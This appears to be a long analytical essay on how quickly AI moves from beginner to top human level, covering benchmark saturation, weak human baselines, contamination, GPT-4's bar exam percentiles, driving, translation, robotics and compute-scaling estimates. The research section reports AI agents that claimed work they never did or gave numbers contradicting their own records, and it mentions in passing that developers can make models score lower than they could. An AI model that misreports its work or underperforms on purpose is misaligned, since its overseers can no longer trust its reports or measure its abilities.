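Designers also want their tests to last, which has the opposite effect. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends designing new tests so that the best models score between 0.1% and 10%. It also reports advice from Ofir Press, who created a well-known programming benchmark, to write questions so hard that models would still score zero if they became three times as good.

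However, a low starting score doesn't mean AI starts at the bottom of the human range. GPT-3.5 scored near chance on GPQA, but skilled people from other fields did only a little better, so most of the human range in science lay below the level the test could measure. By contrast, almost any adult can read handwritten digits.

The GLUE paper treated the gap between AI and human performance as large. It described solving the benchmark as beyond the methods of the time, but AI matched the human baseline within a year. Systems must have improved faster than the benchmark's creators expected, so small initial gaps don't fully explain the trend. The harder tests that followed lasted somewhat longer, and Contextual AI notes that their curves are slightly less steep.

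This way of measuring can make decades of progress look like months. The imaginary chess benchmark of 1996, for example, would have lasted sixteen months. The chart is good evidence of a speed-up only if new tests started as far below the human baseline in skill as old ones did, and nobody has measured whether they did.

### Thousands of benchmarks

The choice of lines can also make a chart with about a dozen lines misleading. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected 3765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Only 1935, or 51%, had results from three or more points in time, so researchers had tried about half the tests once or twice and then stopped using them.

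Ott and colleagues sorted the histories of 654 better-documented benchmarks by shape. Some benchmarks use several measures of performance, which gave 1079 curves:

- 460 curves (43%) rose steadily.
- 378 (35%) came close to their highest level early and then hardly moved.
- 241 (22%) stayed flat for a long time and then rose suddenly.

Quick saturation is therefore common but far from universal. Even the 35% is probably too high, because a curve can flatten before AI reaches the test's ceiling if methods stop improving or researchers lose interest. Ott and colleagues had no human scores for most of the tests, so they measured progress against the best result so far. By that measure, a test on which every system got stuck at 40% would look the same as one that AI had mastered.

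Fame further biases the choice of lines, because people who draw charts tend to use tests their readers have heard of, and a test is more likely to become famous if AI does something impressive on it. The most popular 22% of the language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 78%. In 2023 AI was still well behind people on XTREME, which covers dozens of languages, and on MathQA, where people got 87% and the best system got 54.2%. The chart includes neither, although it does include one test that AI had not yet passed.

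Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks in current use and found that 29 were saturated. They compared the top models with each other, not with people. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get R, and counted a test as saturated if the index e^(−R²) was 0.7 or more, which means that the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

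The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how the study calculated error. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, the study treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Two models that score 90% and 85% on 10,000 questions are about eleven standard errors apart by the usual calculation, but only about one apart by the study's. Using the full number of questions moved 82% of the tests to a different category among the index's five. The order of the tests stayed much the same, but fewer would have counted as saturated.

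If tests now saturate faster, many new ones should already be saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of tests released in the last two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The small difference could mean that new tests saturate almost at once. But the study only included tests with up-to-date leaderboards. Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to drop a test once their models do well on it, so old tests that saturated quickly were probably missing from the study. The difference was also too small to rule out chance.

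Another worry is that models have seen the questions. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public tests and those with hidden questions, and concluded that hiding the questions doesn't protect a test. However, only 4 of the 60 tests had hidden questions, so even substantial protection could have gone unnoticed.

### Who the humans were

The human baseline in chess was the world champion, but language tests have often used whoever was available. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human scores for SuperGLUE, where AI had beaten people on 6 of 10 tasks.

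For six of the tasks, the test's makers hired online crowd workers to answer 100 questions per task, and took the majority vote of five workers on each question. AI systems answered the full set. On one task, with yes-or-no questions about a passage, the workers' 100 questions were only 3% of the total. The workers scored 89.0% and the best system in the comparison scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so AI's lead could easily be chance.

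Low pay and errors in the official answers also lowered the human scores. Workers on one task earned $3.60 an hour. In one question, the passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad, so a careful reader loses a point. An AI system trained on similar questions can learn whatever pattern produces the official answers, including the wrong ones.

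These problems are common. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, note that reviews of human baselines have repeatedly found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different questions for people and AI, and no estimates of uncertainty. Similarly, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the organisers of ARC-AGI-2 give an average human score of 60% without making clear which set of puzzles it refers to.

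A weak human baseline makes the measured crossing end too early, and the effect can be very large. If chess researchers had used modest club players, at the level of the 1960s program MacHack VI, as their baseline, the crossing would have ended ten years after the first complete program instead of 40 to 49. So switching from champions to crowd workers could shorten a measured crossing from decades to one decade. To shorten it to months, the measurement would also have to start late.

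Some recent tests have much better baselines. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in designing experiments, paid 24 specialists to read up on their topic for 4 to 16 hours before attempting the tasks. At least two specialists attempted each task, and the better attempt became the baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Both choices are reasonable, but on specialist work AI could pass those adults years before it passes the specialists.

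Romero and colleagues want to replace the single human score with a scale on which each level stands for a share of the world's population. If p is the share of people who can answer a question, the question's level is −log_B p. With B = 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. This would make it clear which humans AI had passed. But their samples don't cover the world's population, so they ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would do, and such estimates are a weak basis for the scale.

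Other choices make crossings look longer. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) let its two human participants use an AI programming assistant, so its baseline will rise as AI improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI with a human score of 100% on office and household tasks, because people do them routinely. But people make mistakes, so AI could overtake them well before it reaches 100%.

Good baselines will probably stay rare because they are so expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that testing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours each would require 3200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

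### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify. GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Those results suggest that AI crossed most of the range of scores among would-be lawyers between two models released four months apart.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 for most of the analysis and examined which test-takers it was compared with. GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking appears to come from a comparison with people who took the February exam in Illinois. Most of them had failed the exam the previous July, so they were weaker than the usual candidates.

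| Comparison group | GPT-3.5's percentile | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 2nd | about 90th |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 2nd | 62nd |
| People who passed | 0 | 45th |

The last figure follows from the one above it. Of first-time candidates, 62% score below GPT-4 and about 31% score below the usual pass mark of 270. That leaves about 31% who pass but score below GPT-4, which is 45% of the 69% who pass. Martínez's abstract gives 48%, which matches a score of 300. On the essays alone, GPT-4 did better than only 15% of the people who passed.

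GPT-4's score is also uncertain. The researchers who graded the essays didn't use the official marking guide, and at first they didn't grade blind. On the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a plain instruction and 79.5% when the instruction included worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject the conclusion that GPT-4's percentile was too high. But the February candidates are clearly a poor comparison group, whatever GPT-4's exact score.

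The correction changes where AI stood in March 2023 much more than how fast it was improving. AI still rose from the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates with GPT-3.5 to the 62nd with GPT-4. It needed about 34 more exam points to reach their 90th percentile, less than half of what it had just gained. The mistake made an upper crossing seem complete when AI was only around the middle of the qualified lawyers. But it probably dated AI's arrival in the top tenth at most a couple of years too early, which is too little to explain a fall in crossing times from decades to months.

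### Training on the test

The internet text used to train a language model may include questions and answers from the tests later used to score it, a problem researchers call contamination. This raises the model's score without a matching rise in skill, so AI seems to reach the human baseline too early. Chess programs could store known openings, but they still had to beat a live opponent who could play something else. Contamination therefore affects recent crossings more than old ones and makes any speed-up look larger.

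*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 papers on the weaknesses of benchmarks and lists contamination and companies gaming the results among the main ones. It also mentions the opposite problem, that developers can make a model score lower than it could. None of this measures how much contamination shortens a crossing, but a rough calculation helps.

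If a model can answer 60% of a test's questions unaided and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, it will score 68% (20% plus 60% of the remaining 80%). On GPQA Diamond, the scores of OpenAI's models rose by about 2.3 points a month between March 2023 and September 2024. At that rate, eight extra points would bring the end date of the crossing forward by three or four months. The effect is smaller if the leaked questions are mostly easy ones, as Esposito and Zhang expect, because the model would have got many of those right anyway. The effect on the length of the crossing is smaller still if the model at the start had also seen some answers, because the start date then moves earlier too.

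A model that had memorised a whole test would jump from the bottom of the human range to the top at once, so contamination could in principle shrink the crossing time on a single fixed test from decades to nothing. It can't do so in a live contest with new problems, such as the AtCoder finals or the mathematical Olympiad, or on an open problem whose answer nobody knew.

*ALE-Bench* (2025) also provides some direct evidence from programming. It compared models on contests held before and after their training data ended, and none did notably worse on the later ones. An organiser of the contests read the 12 best AI programs and found none that closely resembled a human entry.

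Faulty tests can also hide progress. Akhtar and colleagues describe OpenAI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks taken from real projects. Many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions, which makes the crossing appear later than it was. Scores also increasingly depended on whether a model had seen the projects in training, which makes the crossing appear earlier.

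### Leaderboards and yearly contests

Chess and Go programs played top players in occasional matches and tournaments, while language models come out every few weeks and go straight onto public leaderboards. More frequent results show crossings that a yearly contest would miss.

Suppose AI takes four months to get from one human level to another, and is tested only at a yearly contest. There is a one-in-three chance that a contest falls within those four months, in which case the crossing seems to take a year. Otherwise AI passes both levels between contests, and the crossing seems to take no time. The average over many crossings is still the correct four months. But people are unlikely to record a crossing that seemed to take no time, and if they leave all of those out, every recorded crossing will seem to take a year.

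Yearly contests can therefore make a crossing that took months appear to have taken a year, but not decades, because its start and end are each detected at most a year late. Testing every chess program daily would hardly have changed the forty-odd years that the crossing took in chess.

Frequent testing also gives AI more chances at a lucky score. If twenty systems, each with a true ability of 85%, take a 500-question test, the best will score about 88% by chance. This assumes that their luck is independent, and the gain is probably smaller when they all answer the same questions. At the pace of progress on GPQA Diamond, AI would gain three points in less than two months.

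The choice of summary can matter more. In *ALE-Bench*, OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranked in the top 11.8% of human contestants by rating, but only in the top 22.3% by average performance. A company that wants to announce an expert-level model can report the better figure. The crossing then appears to end earlier, but only by the time AI takes to improve from the top 22% to the top 12%.

### How many slow crossings would have to be missing?

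The upper crossings in chess and programming avoid most of these problems. Both start at a stated human level and end when AI beats top competitors in live contests, so release dates, crowd workers and memorised answers hardly affect them. Starting from about grandmaster level, AI took between 8½ and 18 years to complete the crossing in chess and about a year and a half in programming.

Truncation could still produce that difference. Suppose upper crossings of this kind have always taken anywhere from 1 to 18 years, with every length equally likely. A crossing that began in December 2024, as the one in programming did, would have a one-in-seventeen chance of finishing by December 2026. So if truncation explains the difference, for every skill like programming there should be about sixteen others in which AI reached a similar level at about the same time and still hasn't passed the best humans.

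## Which skills has AI been slow to cross?

Lists of fast crossings usually leave out driving, translation and handling objects, although engineers have worked on all three for decades. The dates for these skills are rougher than those for games because no match like Deep Blue's against Kasparov marks the end of the crossing.

### Driving

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself along a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert. The best entrant drove a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours.

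A learner with a few lessons could probably have done the same, since the course had no ordinary traffic and the organisers supplied the route. So 2005 is a fair date for AI reaching the level of a beginner on an empty road. A car from Carnegie Mellon University had steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States in 1995, but people worked the pedals. In 2007, six vehicles finished a course through a mock town with other cars on the road.

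Thirteen years later, in October 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service to the public near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles this way. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat it as settled that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

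AI therefore took about 20 years to go from driving like a learner on an empty road to driving more safely than the average driver. The average driver is a fairly low standard, because crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In Waymo's 2022 simulations of real fatal crashes, its software avoided 75% of the collisions, while a model of a driver who always pays attention avoided 62.5%. This is the company's own test, but it suggests that the cars are better than most sober drivers too.

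Waymo's driverless cars are better than human drivers only in the selected cities where they operate, and staff are on call to advise a car that gets stuck. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road, though most people with a licence would have got through.

Rare events like this are a large part of why driving took so long. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. By contrast, a Go program can play millions of games against itself in days, and its losses do no harm.

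### Translation

IBM and Georgetown University gave the first public demonstration of machine translation in January 1954, when a computer translated about sixty Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words. In 1966 a committee advising the US government concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. By about 1970 the US Air Force was using the Systran system to get the gist of Russian documents. A beginner with a dictionary could perhaps have done the same, but much more slowly.

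Translation was difficult partly because many sentences depend on knowledge of the world. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen" in 1960. A translator has to know that boxes don't fit inside writing pens, so the pen must be a child's playpen. Programmers could add a rule for any one such sentence, but there were too many to cover this way.

Machine translation improved slowly for decades, and in January 2015 its progress still looked gradual to Grace. Less than two years later, Google replaced its old system with a neural network. Google's researchers had people rate translations from 0 to 6 and found that the new system closed 58% to 87% of the gap between the old system and human translators, depending on the languages.

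In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system matched professional translators on Chinese news. When Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, 2018) showed professional translators whole documents instead of single sentences, the translators preferred the human translations. A system that translates each sentence well can still give the same person two different names in one article.

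AI took about 48 years to go from beginner to professional level in translation when judged on single sentences, and longer when judged on whole documents. Today's language models are much better at keeping a document consistent, and they are probably at professional level on news in major languages. Nobody seems to have shown that they beat the best literary translators, or that they do as well in languages with little written text. As in Go, AI spent most of the 48 years in the lower part of the range, then reached professional level quickly.

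### Handling objects

Robots have worked in factories since 1961, when a General Motors plant installed an arm called Unimate. Almost from the start, such arms were better than people at repeating one fixed movement. Progress has been slower in handling objects that vary in shape and position, which most people can do before they start school.

In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 out of 50 towels, taking an average of 24 minutes each. In 2015 Amazon held a contest in which robots picked assorted products off a shelf. The winner worked at about 30 items an hour and failed on 16% of them, while a person could do a harder version of the job at about 400 an hour with very few mistakes. In 2025 Amazon said its Vulcan robot could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses at roughly the speed of its workers.

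Homes are harder because every kitchen is different. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from late 2025, had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Poor perception is part of the problem even without a robot, since time horizons for computer tasks that depend on looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

| Skill | Start | Best level shown | Time |
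|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2005: learner on an empty road | 2025: safer than the average driver, in selected cities | 20 years |
| Translating news | about 1970: beginner with a dictionary | 2018: professional, on single sentences | about 48 years |
| Picking warehouse items | 2015: under a tenth of a worker's speed | 2025: a worker's speed, on three quarters of item types | 10 years, unfinished |
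| Household chores | 2010: 24 minutes to fold a towel | below an ordinary adult | 16 years, unfinished |

The last two rows start when AI was still below beginner level, so they overstate how long it has spent within the human range. AI may have barely entered that range in household chores.

Physical action doesn't always make a crossing slow. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A racing drone doesn't touch anything, so a simulator can copy its flight accurately, and the program can crash thousands of times in simulation without damaging a real drone. Simulators are much worse at modeling cloth, cables and food.

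### Judgment and research

Current language models lag on some skills that involve no physical action. One judgment task in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, was to design new tests of AI models, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another judgment task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

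AI is still behind at designing tests, but the same report also contains evidence of fast improvement. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier clearly below it. The bar may be low, since it's not obvious how a design could be above it and still be of no use to anyone.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a larger task. They gave the research question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

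The logs show that both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviewers gave good advice, and the human graders later made many of the same criticisms, but the agents didn't know how to use it and mostly added caveats to what they already had.

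Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers. They had also spent months on their own answers, while the agents had six days. A human researcher might not have done well in six days either. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, which the main experiment used, though a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers failed in much the same ways.

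A larger test points in the same direction. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, in fields from plasma physics to chemistry. Scientists at US national laboratories set conditions that each follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 met them all, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records. Strict conditions could explain why no follow-up met them all, but the integrity failures are harder to excuse, because even a weak graduate student knows whether an experiment took place.

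### Simple questions, every time

Language models also get some questions wrong that hardly anyone finds difficult. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple prompts in groups of four close variants. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got between 96% and 98% right in one try. The same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when each had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every repeat.

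The low scores partly reflect how Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, chose the questions. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so models would do better on a random set of simple questions. People aren't perfectly consistent either. A majority of people can do each prompt, but that doesn't mean one person would get all of them right every time.

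But the pattern of errors is consistent with the skills AI has been slow to cross. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Small error rates also add up over long jobs. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time.

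### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Reliability also explains part of the gaps that Naam found between benchmarks and real work, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Those ratios are like-for-like, because each uses the benchmark estimate for the company's own model. The benchmark trend implies that the best models of September 2026 can do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures must be about 12 and 9 minutes.

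A task horizon of twelve minutes at 80% success sounds very short for a company that says it has built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. If the twelve-minute and 46% figures describe similar work, the agents' horizon at 50% success would be roughly two hours, ten times the horizon at 80%. The agents would then often complete long tasks but fail surprisingly many short ones.

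Naam answers three objections, including that Epoch AI's index, which links each model to a task length, may be a poor measure for this purpose, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Such a lead could affect the 133-fold gap but not the 33-fold one, which compares OpenAI's models with one another.

The third objection, that some of the tasks were impossible, is more serious. Employees may ask for things that no one could do with the tools and information available. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80%.

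Errors in METR's timings don't remove the gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If they are too long by that much, the 33-fold gap shrinks to 14-fold. Counting people's failed attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28% to 47% and so widen the gap.

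Who did the timed work could matter more. METR found in 2025 that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's task times are based on its own staff and those in METR's benchmark on newcomers, that difference could account for most of the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of between 2 and 7. The real gap is therefore probably much smaller than in Naam's figures, but it is unlikely to be zero.

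### Are checkable and open-ended skills moving apart?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think these results are part of a pattern. They argue that most evidence of AI doing AI research comes from tasks where success is easy to check, that progress on those tasks has been rapid, and that there is a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which works well when a computer can check for success and badly when people don't agree on what success is, or when it takes a year to find out whether an attempt succeeded.

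The evidence for a gap is fairly good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also tentatively concludes that it can't. But showing that the gap is growing requires measuring both kinds of skill on at least two dates, and each of the shadow experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, covers only one. METR's test-design task has results from two dates, which show improvement, but nobody can say whether a step from clearly below the bar to borderline above it is larger or smaller than a year's progress in programming.

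The distinction between the two kinds of task also has exceptions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention by a person after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. This was a long, messy real-world task, though the app itself was easy. Conversely, Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Such code can usually be tested for correctness and speed, so a task can be hard for AI even when there is a good way to check the result.

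Persuasion is the best counterexample. It has no right answer, and a speaker can say almost anything. Yet *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Experiments around the end of 2022 had found that policy messages by OpenAI's GPT-3 moved readers about as much as messages by ordinary people. AI therefore took about three and a half years to go from matching ordinary people to surpassing experts, although the earlier experiments used written messages rather than conversations.

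Persuasion, like programming, gives quick and clear results. A researcher can ask people's opinion before and after a conversation, or count the money they give, and repeat this with thousands of people in a week. AI can improve quickly even on an open-ended task if each attempt soon gets a meaningful score. So Kapoor and colleagues are right that feedback matters, but "open-ended" is the wrong name for the problem.

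Research seldom provides that. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

Developers may be able to get better feedback on research ideas by collecting ratings from scientists. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists on ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Existing AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A fairly small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than the best of those judges, and agreed with the scientists about as well as human peer reviewers agree with each other. But the model predicts which ideas scientists will like, and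 they tended to like ideas that resembled their own. Finding out whether an idea is correct still takes an experiment.

### What the slow crossings share

Three features recur in the skills that AI still hasn't fully crossed: contact with varied physical objects, rare failures that do serious damage, and slow or unclear feedback. Household robots have to handle varied objects and, to a lesser extent, avoid rare but serious failures. With driving, the problem is mostly serious crashes, which are so rare that feedback is slow too. Research and test design have slow or unclear feedback. AI has passed the experts in drone racing and persuasion, though both look like slow cases at first. In both, feedback is fast and clear, and failures do little damage.

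None of this explains why chess took 40 to 49 years, since chess has no physical difficulty, a lost game harms nobody, and the result is never in doubt. Translation took about as long, and the need for human readers to judge quality was at most part of the reason. Work on both began when computers were extremely weak, so an early start can make a crossing long whatever the skill. It's fairer to compare skills over the same years. Between 2015 and 2026, AI went from strong amateur to above the best human in Go and from below beginner to above the best human in programming, while household robots, which were very slow in 2015, became only somewhat faster.

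These cases include few of the slow upper crossings needed for truncation to explain the trend. AI hasn't reached professional level in household work or research, so its upper crossings there haven't begun. Translation is the best candidate. AI has been near professional level on news since 2018 and has no clear win over the best translators, but that may be only because nobody has tested it against them.

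## How much of the shortening comes from more computing power, money and research effort?

Computers were extremely weak when work on chess and translation began, and that alone might explain why both took decades. A simple formula lets us check:

crossing time = W / g

Here W is the width of the human range in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, and g is how many orders of magnitude effective compute grows each year. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into an AI system, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same results from a tenth of the computing power, effective compute has risen by one order of magnitude. If a range is six orders of magnitude wide and effective compute grows by half an order a year, the crossing takes twelve years.

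Money buys computing power, and researchers find better algorithms. Both raise g, which shortens a crossing. The width depends on the skill and the kind of AI, not on spending.

### Chess and Go

Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, according to Grace. The 2000 points from beginner to world champion therefore take 33 to 67 doublings, or 10 to 20 orders of magnitude more computing power. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, programs would take 50 to 100 years to cross that range through better hardware alone.

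The crossing from beginner to clearly above the best human took 49 years, enough time for computing power to double about 33 times. Those doublings were worth 1000 to 2000 points, so hardware explains at least half of the climb, and nearly all of it if each doubling added 60 points.

Better software probably supplied a good part of the rest. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that, in areas of computing that included chess, better algorithms produced roughly 50% to 100% as much gain as better hardware. If that holds for the whole 2000-point rise, software supplied between a third and a half of it, and hardware gave 30 to 40 points per doubling, near the bottom of the usual range. Without better software, the crossing would then have taken 74 to 98 years.

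Extra money buys a more powerful computer, and one with 100 times the power of an ordinary machine is 6.6 doublings ahead, or ten years at the pace of Moore's law. This partly explains why Deep Blue, a supercomputer, beat Kasparov nine years before a program on a home computer passed the human rating record. But a constant advantage in power brings forward the start of a crossing as much as the end. Spending shortens the crossing only if it grows along the way, and in chess it fell, from the large IBM mainframe that ran Bernstein's program in 1957 to a home computer.

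We can separate the effect of hardware from that of software more directly in Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that a version of AlphaGo with 176 graphics chips won 77% of its games against a version with 8. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 210 Elo points. Going from 8 chips to 176 takes about four and a half doublings, so each doubling of the number of chips added about 47 points, much the same as in chess.

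The version with 8 chips had already won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It won most of its games even when the strongest of those programs started with four extra stones. At 47 points per doubling, extra hardware during play can't account for such a large lead. Most of the lead came from neural networks that DeepMind had trained beforehand, which took a lot of computing as well as new ideas. Go's quick crossing from professional level to above the best human therefore followed a sudden rise in effective compute at one company, while ordinary hardware kept improving at its usual pace.

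### From the median professional to the best

The numbers for recent models come from Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It measures skill in standard deviations within a profession and assumes skill is normally distributed. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone four above ranks 63rd, and someone five above would be slightly better than the best person in the field.

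Greenblatt estimates that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of skill. The best professional is five standard deviations above the median, so crossing that gap takes 4.2 orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, so AI goes from the level of the median professional to that of the best in about 3.5 years.

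This estimate puts only part of the extra computing into skill. Greenblatt assumes that each tenfold increase in computing is also used to run three times as many copies of the AI, each 1.25 times as fast. If a developer cared only about skill, its AI might cross the range sooner.

AI may cross the top of the range more slowly than the rest. Greenblatt also considers a model based on rank, in which each order of magnitude of effective compute improves the AI's rank by a factor of 20, say from 1000th to 50th. This model applies only within about the top quarter of the profession. The table compares the two models, with effective compute growing by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year.

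| Rank among two million | Time, by standard deviations | Time, by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000th to 50,000th | 8 months | 6 months |
| 50,000th to 2,700th | 8 months | 10 months |
| 2,700th to 63rd | 8 months | 13 months |
| 63rd to the best | 8 months | 14 months |

Greenblatt prefers the standard-deviation model overall but expects the rank model to be more accurate around the top humans, because AI has historically taken longer to pass them than the standard-deviation model implies. Chess fits this, since programs gained rating points much more slowly after reaching grandmaster level.

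Competitive programming provides another test of the two models. In December 2024, o3 was rated above 99.8% of Codeforces contestants, which would rank it around 200th if about 100,000 people compete. From there, the standard-deviation model predicts that AI would reach the best human in about a year, and the rank model predicts a year and a half, which is about how long AI took. This result favors the rank model, but it is only one case, and o3's rating came from simulated contests.

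### How solid is 1.2 standard deviations?

Greenblatt estimates the gain at a bit above 1 standard deviation per order of magnitude of effective compute, with huge error bars. The estimate is based partly on how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 in exams where the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, an American university entrance test, 1.2 higher on the law school entrance test, and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. Greenblatt takes the typical gain as about 1 standard deviation and GPT-4's advantage in effective compute as 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, which gives 0.7 to 1 standard deviation per order of magnitude.

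The estimate depends heavily on the choice of exam. On the bar exam, AI rose from the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 62nd by Martínez's corrected figures, a gain of 2.4 standard deviations. Using that exam alone would more than double the estimate.

The other main source is OpenAI's reasoning models. Greenblatt judges that the steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 were each worth about 1 standard deviation on Codeforces and on AIME, a school mathematics contest. OpenAI's published Codeforces percentiles imply steps of about 0.9 and 1.6 standard deviations. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computing power as o1, and Greenblatt finds a similar ratio plausible between o1-preview and o1.

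That tenfold increase was in reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns by trial and error. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a developer's computing, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by more than five. The first few tenfold increases therefore required much less additional computing than later ones will.

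Two other methods give much faster crossings. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, rose from roughly the level of the 1000th best player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. Greenblatt counts that as about 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the computing, or more than 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing. But progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, and DeepMind's larger final version seems to have needed more computing to reach the same levels. Greenblatt settles on 2 to 4 for AlphaGo Zero, and perhaps 1 if the program isn't allowed to search ahead during play.

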